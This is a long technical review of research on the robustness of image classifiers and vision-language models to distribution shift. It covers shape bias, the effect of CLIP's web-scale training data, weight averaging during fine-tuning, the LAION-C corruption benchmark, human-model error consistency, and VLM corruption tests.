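Across 16 networks that Hermann and colleagues trained with the same settings, architectures with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have more shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper found the opposite, but they varied the training rather than the architecture, so the two results are compatible. The correlation between shape bias and accuracy therefore depends on which networks are compared.

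Vision-language models learn from pictures with captions. CLIP, the best-known example, trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption get similar representations. It can then classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "an image of a cat". In their test, Burgert and colleagues found that CLIP's image network had the overall pattern closest to people's. They suggest this is because CLIP learns from language, but CLIP also trained on a far larger and more varied set of pictures than the ImageNet networks did, and the test can't separate the effect of language from the effect of the pictures.

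In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) followed one CLIP model through 65 epochs of training. For each cue-conflict picture, they checked whether the model matched it more closely with a description of the shape or of the texture. They also measured how much of its accuracy on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) the model lost under Gaussian noise.

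Early in training, the model strongly preferred texture and was most sensitive to noise. Both tendencies then declined, and their curves had a correlation of 0.62. How closely the model matched human judgments of distortion severity also peaked early and then declined. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues propose that a shift from simple visual features to more abstract, shape-based ones caused all three changes.

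That may be right, but almost any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate. The model also got better at classifying images over the same period, which alone could have made it less sensitive to noise. A more convincing test would change the model's shape bias without changing the rest of its training, as Mummadi and colleagues tried to do with ResNet-18.

### Recent attempts to increase shape bias

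Researchers have continued trying to build shape bias into networks, with small gains. For example, the 2025 method by Ranabhat and colleagues barely changed average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, looked for a method that needs almost no retraining. They spaced out the values that each max-pooling step compares, so that each result covers a wider area. They expected this to favour overall shape. They kept the convolutional weights fixed and trained only the final classification layer on the new task.

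They also proposed a score for deciding when to use the method. An algorithm smooths away the fine texture in each picture but keeps the strong edges, and the score measures how similar the picture is before and after. A score near 1 means that the picture contains little fine texture. The table compares an ordinary ResNeXt-50 with the modified version and with an existing network that was trained on ImageNet with widely spaced convolutions.

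| Pictures | Score | Ordinary | Wider pooling | Wider convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.999 | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 0.989 | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Anime faces | 0.821 | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Traffic signs | 0.810 | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Textures | 0.709 | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 0.699 | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

Sawada and colleagues recommend the wider pooling for datasets with a score above 0.8. Four of the six qualify, but accuracy rose on only two of them, by 0.5 and 1.7 points. These are small datasets, so the gains amount to about 7 more silhouettes and 16 more traffic signs classified correctly. The score better predicted whether the wider convolutions would help, which they did on all four.

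The study includes neither corrupted images nor a cue-conflict test, so it is not evidence about robustness and does not establish that wider pooling increased shape bias. The clearest effect is a drop in accuracy on dog breeds, of 12.8 points with wider pooling and 26.5 with wider convolutions. ImageNet contains many dog breeds, and many of them have similar outlines and differ mainly in their coats. Texture is a legitimate clue for those classes, and a network that ignores it will make more mistakes even on clear photographs.

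## Whether web-scale training data teaches generalisation or removes the shift

Extra training data helped on several natural shifts in Taori and colleagues' comparison, but only slightly on ImageNetV2. OpenAI's vision-language model CLIP, released in 2021, did much better. It was trained on 400 million pictures from the web, some of which probably looked like the pictures in the test sets. Its scores could therefore mean that it generalises better, or that the test sets were no longer a shift from its training data.

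### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), trains an image network *g* and a text network *h* together. The inner product of their outputs for a picture *x* and a caption *s*, ⟨*g*(*x*), *h*(*s*)⟩, measures how well the two match. For a batch of *B* pairs, the loss for the pictures is

$$L=-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\ln\frac{e^{\langle g(x_i),\,h(s_i)\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{\langle g(x_i),\,h(s_j)\rangle/\tau}}$$

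where *τ* controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The loss is low when each picture matches its own caption much better than the other captions in the batch. A second term does the same for captions, with the pictures as the alternatives. This is a contrastive objective, because the network learns from the contrast between true and false pairs. According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's announcement of the model, the network had to pick the right caption out of 32,768.

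To classify a picture, CLIP chooses the best match among phrases *s*ⱼ, one for each class:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{j}\,\langle g(x),h(s_j)\rangle$$

CLIP's classification is called zero-shot because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. CLIP never trained on ImageNet's labels, so ImageNet is a reference test for it rather than its training distribution.

### CLIP's results under natural shift

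OpenAI compared its best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet that had the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.2%. On ImageNetV2, which repeats ImageNet's data collection, CLIP scored 70.1% and the ResNet 64.3%. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions, CLIP scored 88.9% and the ResNet 37.7%. CLIP also scored 60.2% on ImageNet-Sketch, where an ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 25%.

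Because the two models were equally accurate on ImageNet, the differences are close to CLIP's effective robustness, which is its accuracy beyond what ImageNet-trained models with the same ImageNet accuracy would reach. The 5.8-point difference on ImageNetV2 is more impressive than it looks, because years of work on augmentation and architecture had produced hardly any models that were more accurate on ImageNetV2 than their ImageNet accuracy predicted.

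CLIP's advantage doesn't extend to every kind of change. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that all the CLIP models it tested had higher effective robustness than standard ImageNet models on natural shifts, but that CLIP generally brought no improvement on the rest of the benchmark.

### Captions, objective, size or pictures

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of its robustness:

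| Possible cause | What varied | What stayed the same | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions during training | Captions or class labels | Pictures and image network | None |
| Phrases at test time | Templates and class names | One trained CLIP model | None beyond the effect of lower accuracy |
| Contrastive objective | Several contrastive methods | ImageNet's pictures | Little or none |
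| Number of pictures | Random subsets, in earlier studies | Mix of pictures | None |
| Choice of pictures | ImageNet or a varied web collection | Type of training, as far as possible | Large |

Testing the effect of captions required images with both captions and class labels. Fang and colleagues traced 463,622 of ImageNet's training images back to Flickr and recovered their titles, descriptions and tags. They trained one ResNet-50 on the captions, as in CLIP, and another on the class labels. When accuracy under natural shift was plotted against ImageNet accuracy, both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Initialising the caption-trained model with the text network from OpenAI's trained CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

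Next they tried to reproduce the robustness with almost no language. They started with YFCC-15M, 14.8 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP training produces robust models, and trained a vision transformer on the pictures alone with the label-free method SimCLR. To teach it the ImageNet classes, they searched the captions for class names, which gave them labels for 1.7 million pictures. This model had 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift. A CLIP model trained on the full set with its captions had 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

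Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training images. Captions help indirectly, because they let researchers use a varied collection of images that nobody has sorted into classes. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports the same pattern in a wider range of models. Models pretrained on any of six web collections were robust, while those pretrained on captioned ImageNet images were not.

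The evidence that captions don't improve robustness is strong for small models, but the best model trained on the recovered captions reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit at higher accuracy. The evidence on dataset size comes only from subsets of existing datasets.

Fang and colleagues also identify diversity as the important property, but they compared whole datasets and did not vary diversity separately. YFCC-15M and the captioned part of ImageNet both come from Flickr, so the site can't explain the difference in robustness between models trained on them. The cause is presumably how people selected the pictures. Models trained on a less selective collection may be more robust because the pictures are varied or because they include sketches and paintings.

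### Removing the pictures closest to the test sets

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures, for near copies of test pictures. LAION-400M contained near copies of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's own training set contained near copies of 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION was up to 69% accurate on sketches with close copies in its training data and 35% accurate on sketches with no similar training picture. The copies may not have caused the higher accuracy, because a typical drawing of a common object is easier to recognise and also more likely to have a similar picture online.

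To test for a causal effect, they removed pictures and retrained CLIP from scratch. They measured the similarity *s* of two pictures by the angle between their representations in an existing CLIP model. For each test picture *t*, they looked up the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture *x* that was closer still:

$$s(t,x)\;>\;\max_{z\in\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)$$

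One experiment started with a deduplicated version of LAION with about 200 million pictures and added ImageNet's training pictures to it. It removed every LAION picture that was more similar to a test picture than the closest ImageNet picture was. For example, if the test picture is a sketch of a dog and the closest ImageNet picture has a similarity of 0.6, a LAION sketch of another dog with a similarity of 0.8 has to go, but a sketch of a cat with a similarity of 0.55 can stay. After this pruning, LAION was no closer to the test sets than ImageNet was.

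| Pictures removed from training | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| 8.3 million close to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
| 5.7 million close to ImageNet-R | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 45.1% |
| 12.4 million close to any of six test sets | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

CLIP kept most of its accuracy when close matches to the test pictures were removed from its training data. It scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, whereas an ordinary ImageNet model with 68.3% on ImageNet would score about 14%. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage on sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues took this as a sign that CLIP learns features that generalise better because its data is large and diverse. They also pointed out that sketches of other animals and objects were still in the training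 set, so CLIP might recognise a sketched dog by combining what it had learned about sketches and about dogs.

### Removing a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues then removed the sketches of cats as well (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted the other LAION pictures. A picture counted as natural if it kept fine surface texture and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most drawings and logos. Strict thresholds excluded doubtful cases, leaving 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions. At least 7.9% of the LAION pictures were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's.

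The test sets also mixed natural pictures with renditions. In a hand-checked sample of 1,000 pictures from ImageNet-R, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore cleaned the test sets with the same classifiers before comparing CLIP models, each trained on 57 million pictures. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of natural pictures and seven sets of renditions.

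| Training pictures | Natural test pictures | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained on a random sample of LAION. Their accuracy on natural pictures did not fall, so the loss cannot be explained by the filtered training set being worse overall. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training pictures as with 57 million. The true effect may be slightly larger, because the classifiers used for filtering were imperfect and probably missed some renditions.

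### Why the two results are compatible

The earlier pruning had left most of the renditions in place. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their new classifiers on the most heavily pruned training set of 2023 and found that at least 6.4% of it, around 11 million pictures, were renditions. Pruning had removed the sketches that most resembled the test sketches, but the 2023 model could still learn what a sketch looks like from millions of others.

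So to recognise a sketched dog, CLIP needs many sketches in its training data, but none has to be nearly identical to the test image. Recognising the dog from sketches of other things and photographs of dogs is still a useful kind of generalisation, but it is a much smaller step than ImageNet models have to make, because ImageNet contains hardly any drawings. The comparison with the 14% expected of an ImageNet model was therefore unfair, even though the pruning had matched the two training sets by nearest picture.

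Mayilvahanan and colleagues say the 2024 result directly challenges the 2023 study, which came from largely the same group. The result challenges the study's interpretation more than its measurement. For sketches and paintings, training on web data mostly removes the shift.

For new photographs the answer is less clear. The model trained only on natural pictures had about the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A as models trained on unfiltered LAION, so drawings don't explain CLIP's robustness there. Near copies don't explain it either, since removing the 266,000 pictures closest to ObjectNet changed accuracy on it by only 0.3 points. But a web collection surely contains many chairs photographed from above, and neither study removed unusual viewpoints or odd backgrounds as a group, the way the second removed renditions. The 2023 study notes that the kind of picture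 in ImageNet-A is hard even to define, so a similar experiment would be difficult.

### Choosing and mixing the pictures

These experiments are also relevant to data curation, the selection of training images. In the 2024 study, replacing 13 million of 57 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so training on photographs had helped them recognise renditions too. The best ratio is uncertain because the paper's text recommends between one and three photographs per rendition, while a figure caption reverses the ratio.

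In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept only the 100 million LAION images most similar to six ImageNet-based test sets. A CLIP model trained on them roughly matched one trained on twice as many images. This was a good way to save computation, but it would be circular to treat the result as evidence of robustness, because they had chosen the training images for their similarity to the test sets.

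The same concern applies to newer models such as DINOv3, which learned from uncaptioned web images and also scores well on renditions and sketches. These scores fit Fang and colleagues' finding that captions are unnecessary, but without a version trained only on photographs, they don't show how DINOv3 would handle a style it had never seen.

### Why fine-tuning can undo the gain

A company that wants the best accuracy on its own images will usually fine-tune a model such as CLIP, which means training it further on labelled examples of the task. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a large CLIP model on ImageNet in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021). This raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2% but lowered its average accuracy on five natural distribution shifts from 73.4% to 68.6%.

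Fine-tuning optimises the model only for lower error on ImageNet's training images, so the model may come to rely more on textures or backgrounds that are misleading on other images. OpenAI compares this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past papers. The comparison is plausible, but Wortsman and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy, not which features the model had stopped using.

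ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to how much robustness a model loses in fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model with two different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. The two versions' accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points under distribution shift.

### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues' remedy, WiSE-FT, takes the weights *θ*₀ from before fine-tuning and *θ*₁ from after it, and averages them one by one:

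$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

They recommend *α* = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. The averaged network is the same size as the original and runs no slower.

| CLIP model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 60.9% | 69.1% | 77.7% |
| After fine-tuning | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 63.3% | 65.4% |
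| Average of the two | 86.8% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 64.7% | 71.1% | 79.9% |

The averaged model beat both of its parents on every test set, including ImageNet. Its effective robustness is still lower than the original CLIP's, because its higher ImageNet accuracy raises the accuracy it is predicted to reach on the other test sets. For ImageNetV2, a rough prediction comes from a line on the logit scale through AlexNet (56.5% on ImageNet, 44.0% on ImageNetV2) and the best model in Recht and colleagues' original test (82.9% and 72.2%). The line predicts ImageNetV2 accuracies of 64.5%, 76.6% and 77.4% for the three models in the table, so their effective robustness is about 6.0 points before fine-tuning, 0.2 after it and 2.1 with averaged weights. On this test set, averaging restored about a third of the effective robustness lost in fine-tuning, while raising accuracy by 9 points over the original.

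Averaging is easiest to understand when fine-tuning changes only the last layer, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' scores for each class. Suppose the original model gives a sketched cat a score of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", while the fine-tuned model gives 1 and 1.5. The averages are 2 and 1.25, so the answer is "cat". The averaged scores favour the more confident model's answer, and Wortsman and colleagues found that the original model tended to be more confident on shifted pictures and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet.

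This explanation doesn't apply to averaging whole networks, because a network's output is not a simple sum of its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points normally gives a network no better than chance. Here the fine-tuned model started from the original one, and accuracy stayed high along the straight line between their weights. Earlier researchers had found the same for pairs of networks fine-tuned from one starting point. Wortsman and colleagues leave open how the errors on familiar and shifted pictures are connected along that line.

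Averaging also helped on datasets other than ImageNet. Under the shifts in WILDS, it raised performance over ordinary fine-tuning by 3.5 points on satellite images and 6.2 on wildlife photographs, and lowered it by at most 0.3 points on images from the training distribution. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) has since applied the method to language models, averaging the weights from an early and a late stage of fine-tuning to keep the early model's more varied answers.

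### What data can replace

Architecture seems to matter little for robustness to natural shifts when a model is trained on enough suitable images. Fang and colleagues note that the original CLIP experiments compared different architectures and sizes and found no effect on robustness. Training on renditions also provides the robustness that researchers had hoped to get from shape bias. Adding 13 million renditions to the training set raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points, while Wang and colleagues' redesign of a convolutional network raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by about 7 points. The experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but no change of architecture described so far has produced a similar gain on this kind of shift.

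Inductive bias affects a model's predictions only where the training data do not determine the answer, and web data leave fewer such cases. That is enough for a user who wants to sort paintings, but models trained on web data are still unreliable in the remaining cases. CLIP learned to read text in pictures, yet it recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, compared with 99.75% for people. OpenAI cites this as an example of poor generalisation to pictures that the training data did not cover. In Wortsman and colleagues' tests, CLIP scored below 30% on the satellite and wildlife tasks until they fine-tuned it on pictures from those tasks.

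With enough photographs, a model might eventually learn to recognise drawings too. The model trained only on photographs recognised 17.8% of renditions, far above chance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the gap to persist at larger scales because it was stable up to 57 million images, but this is an extrapolation, since the largest web collections have billions.

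## How to test models that have already seen the common corruptions

Image datasets collected from the web include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed photographs, as well as sketches and paintings. A high score on ImageNet-C therefore no longer shows that a web-trained model can handle unfamiliar corruptions. Researchers have responded by building benchmarks with more unusual distortions, and others that test how well a model answers questions about corrupted images.

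### Signs that ImageNet-C is wearing out

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched the web collection LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures. They also found that modern models had levelled off on ImageNet-C, with average accuracy staying close to or above 60% as the corruptions grew stronger. The models' scores were close together on a version of ImageNet-C with only 16 broad classes, but varied widely on the new benchmark, LAION-C.

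An accuracy of 60% still leaves many errors, so ImageNet-C is saturated mainly in that it no longer separates good models clearly. Li and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 27% for nine web-trained models on LAION-C, compared with about 10% on other benchmarks. The larger figure probably includes differences between mild and strong distortions. The four models in the detailed results have the same web pretraining, and their averages range only from 36.4% to 57.3%.

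The ranking of models on the old benchmark also still predicts much of their ranking on the new one. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the two rankings put about 83% of pairs in the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.66).

The search shows that web data overlaps with ImageNet-C, but not how much of a model's score is due to the overlap. Measuring that would require retraining the model without blurred, noisy and compressed pictures, much as Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP without renditions.

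### The six distortions of LAION-C

LAION-C starts from 273 ImageNet validation photographs in each of 16 classes, such as bird, boat and chair. Six artificial distortions, each at five intensities, turn these into 131,040 images. Li and colleagues set the intensities so that accuracy would fall from nearly perfect to chance.

They also checked that the distorted pictures were still recognisable by fine-tuning a large vision transformer, pretrained on two billion web pictures, on more than 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the same six distortions. The last two columns give its accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

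| Distortion | What it does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colours | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
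| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The distorted pictures evidently still contain enough information to identify most objects, although the fine-tuned model may use features that people don't. Two of the values from before fine-tuning are uncertain, because the paper's results for each intensity average 12.3% for geometric shapes and 45.4% for stickers, which does not match the summary.

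Li and colleagues call the fine-tuned accuracies an upper bound that no normal model should be expected to reach. But a CLIP model from OpenAI, fine-tuned only on ordinary ImageNet images, scored 98.6% on the luminance checkerboard, slightly above that bound. This distortion was nearly saturated for the best models from the start.

### Whether the distortions are really unfamiliar

Li and colleagues give three arguments that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C. One is that the search found many pictures like those in ImageNet-C. They don't report a similar search for mosaics or glitches, which are also established styles of digital art. A public program for making glitch art inspired their glitch effect.

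Models also do worse on LAION-C, but this is weak evidence that its pictures are new to them. A picture can be familiar and still hard to classify, and a completely black one is impossible to classify however many black pictures a model has seen. The argument is also partly circular, because the dataset was designed to produce low accuracy. Li and colleagues chose their distortions after early tests had shown that models coped well with simpler ones, and then strengthened them until a standard vision transformer or people did no better than chance.

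The remaining argument uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of pictures through the features a network computes from them. If *μ* is the average of the features in a collection and Σ their covariance, which describes how they vary together, then

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

With features from a CLIP model, the distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This is better evidence because it doesn't depend on classification accuracy. But part of the distance could come from the choice of objects or the strength of the distortions. Measuring the distance from LAION to the same photographs without distortion would help separate these effects.

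An average distance can miss rare examples, as it can in Mintun and colleagues' comparison of augmentations with corruptions. If one in 10,000 pictures in LAION-400M were a mosaic, a model would train on 40,000 mosaics in each pass through the data.

Training methods can also make a distortion familiar. Some models learn by reconstructing hidden parts of images, which resembles seeing past stickers. The four models trained this way had the highest sticker scores of the 16 vision models in the detailed results, from 34.6% to 53.4%. But two of them had the lowest scores on geometric shapes, at under 12%, so practice with hidden parts didn't help with every kind of covering. LAION-C is probably less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C, but the evidence doesn't establish that its distortions are new to them.

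### The best models and the best people

Li and colleagues also tested 19 students in a darkened laboratory. The students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student gave 600 responses, for a total of 11,400. The table compares the students' results with those of EVA-G, the vision transformer with the highest overall score, and with the best result for each distortion among the 18 models in the detailed results.

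| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 78.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 53.4% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | – |

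Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best people, and call this a paradigm shift. EVA-G has a large overall lead, but it comes entirely from the last three distortions, and the best person beat it on the other three. Older networks remain far behind, with a ResNet-50 averaging 19.9%. The chatbots GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.1% and 50.2%, between the average person and the best one.

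Comparing the best model with the best person also favours the models, because there are more of them. The study covered 58 models, though only some appear in every analysis. Each person apparently saw two distortions, so the best person on a distortion is the best of about six. If accuracy were normally distributed in both groups, with the same mean and a standard deviation of five points, the best of 58 models would be about 11.5 points above average and the best of six people about 6.3. The models would therefore lead by about five points even though the two groups were equally accurate on average. With 16 models, the lead would be 2.5 points.

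Luck has the opposite effect, because the highest human score is more likely to include good luck. Each person's score on a distortion comes from about 300 pictures and has a standard error of nearly three points, while each model classified thousands. Neither effect could account for the models' leads of 35 points on the checkerboard and 41 on geometric shapes, but the differences on the first three distortions are too small to show whether people or models are better.

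High accuracy on images with stickers may not mean that a model recognises the object well. At the highest intensity, the stickers cover about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that models use the visible background, such as a patch of water behind a boat. This would help in the test but fail if the boat were on a trailer.

### Whether people and models make the same mistakes

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on different pictures. Error consistency measures how often both are right or both are wrong on the same picture, beyond what chance would produce. If their accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂, and *p*ₒ is the share of pictures on which they agree in this sense, then

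$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

If a person and a model are both 80% accurate and their errors are unrelated, they would agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, on 68% of pictures. If they agree on 84%, *κ* is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict.

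*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains that differences in accuracy limit how high *κ* can be. On the luminance checkerboard, the best model is right 98.6% of the time and the average person 53.1%. Even if the model failed only on pictures that people also got wrong, *κ* could not exceed 0.03, so a low value there would be almost no evidence about how the model recognises objects. Klein and colleagues recommend tests on which people are right half the time, because *κ* then equals the share of outcomes that a model would have to copy from people to produce the observed agreement. LAION-C comes close to this overall, with an average human accuracy of 47%.

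Across LAION-C, Li and colleagues found values between models and people from 0 to 0.4, though a figure caption gives 0.15 to 0.45. They note that this matches the range in *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2021), which compared 52 models with people on 17 kinds of altered picture. Accuracy has risen since then, but Li and colleagues conclude that the models have not become more human-like.

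The match between the two ranges is weak evidence, because the studies seem to have calculated *κ* differently. Geirhos and colleagues calculated it separately for each distortion and strength, then averaged the results. Li and colleagues describe comparing each model with a single list of human responses, which suggests they pooled the intensities. Suppose a person and a model each classify 90% of mildly distorted pictures and 20% of strongly distorted ones correctly, and their errors are otherwise unrelated. Within each intensity *κ* is 0, but pooling equal numbers of mildly and strongly distorted pictures raises it to 0.49, because the person and the model both make more errors on the strongly distorted ones.

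LAION-C also has no human ceiling, because only one person saw each picture and agreement between people can't be measured. In a test with silhouettes, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) showed every picture to ten people and used their average agreement with one another as the ceiling. It too found that a model's accuracy and its agreement with people can diverge.

Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 data with confidence intervals, which many earlier studies, including LAION-C, had left out. In their simulations, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 pictures, roughly the size of the gap Geirhos and colleagues had found between people and machines. The reanalysis still found the general gap, but many differences between individual models were not statistically significant. It is therefore reasonable to say that accurate models still make different errors from people, but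 ranking models by how human their errors look is much less reliable.

### Questions about corrupted pictures

Many current models answer written questions about a picture instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. Such a model can sometimes guess the answer from the question alone, so a corruption test needs a comparison without the picture. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, call the difference visual gain and express the damage from a corruption as a share of it:

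$$\mathrm{VG}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{no image}},\qquad \mathrm{RCE}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{VG}}$$

They tested 11 open models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families, with 4 to 30 billion weights. They used 49 kinds of alteration, 42 with three severities each and seven that are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. The questions came from MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and MMMU-Pro, which tests university-level reasoning. The visual gain averaged 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so losing five points removes about a tenth of the gain on MMBench and over 40% on MMMU-Pro.

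The next table gives the average loss on MMBench, in percentage points, for two of the families.

| Corruption | Qwen3-VL: low, medium, high | InternVL3.5: low, medium, high |
|---|---|---|
| Enlargement | 2.3, 13.1, 28.7 | 3.8, 17.6, 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8, 6.0, 25.3 | 0.8, 7.9, 26.3 |
| Frosted glass blur | 7.0, 5.6, 4.1 | 9.8, 8.3, 7.1 |
| Shot noise | 0.6, 2.2, 5.1 | 3.3, 6.0, 12.4 |
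| JPEG compression | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 |

Strong JPEG compression lowered these models' scores by less than one point, as we would expect if they had trained on many compressed pictures. Saxena and colleagues describe the models as "semantically strong but spatially fragile" because enlarging or warping a picture lowered scores the most. They suspect this happens because the models divide pictures into patches. But enlarging a picture doesn't by itself remove information, so the loss may depend on how the software crops or resizes the picture afterwards.

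Some of the other losses may not be failures of robustness. Turning pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, and inverting their colours lowered them by 10.1. These changes can alter the right answer to questions such as which object is on top or what colour a car is, but the scoring still uses the original answer.

### Whether higher severity is always harder

ImageNet-C's design assumes that each corruption becomes harder as its severity rises. Saxena and colleagues checked this for every combination of model and corruption, and counted a violation whenever a model lost more accuracy at one severity than at the next higher one. They found violations in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro.

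Chance could produce many of these violations. If a corruption has no real effect, its three small losses will be in ascending order only about one time in six. If two thirds of the corruptions were harmless and the rest perfectly ordered, the violation rate would still be about 56%. On MMMU-Pro, half of the combinations lower accuracy by at most one point, or about five of the 532 questions, even at high severity. Saxena and colleagues fixed the random settings of every corruption and argue that the violations therefore reflect true model behaviour. Fixing the settings makes the results repeatable, but a different sample of questions could still reverse many of the small differences.

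Frosted glass blur is a more convincing exception, because the mildest version did the most damage in both families in the table. This is probably because of how the benchmark defines severity. Frosted glass blur shuffles pixels and smooths the picture, but the published settings vary only the amount of smoothing. More smoothing may hide the shuffled pixels, so the "high" version could be easier to recognise. The result is a good reason to check severity scales on new models, but it doesn't show that models are generally more accurate on more degraded pictures.

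Saxena and colleagues also point out that mild glass blur lowers performance by 8.1 points on average, while an extreme change in brightness lowers it by 1.6. How bad an image looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to which corruption will lower performance most. This is consistent with ImageNet-C's assumption, which concerns the order of severities within one corruption.

### Changes that accuracy hides

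In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) built a smaller benchmark, Bench-C, from questions on which corruption makes a difference. They started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions and ran three small models on them under 19 corruptions at five severities. They kept questions for which every model's answer changed with severity, then favoured those with larger changes and more varied content. This left 849 questions, with 80,655 corrupted versions in total.

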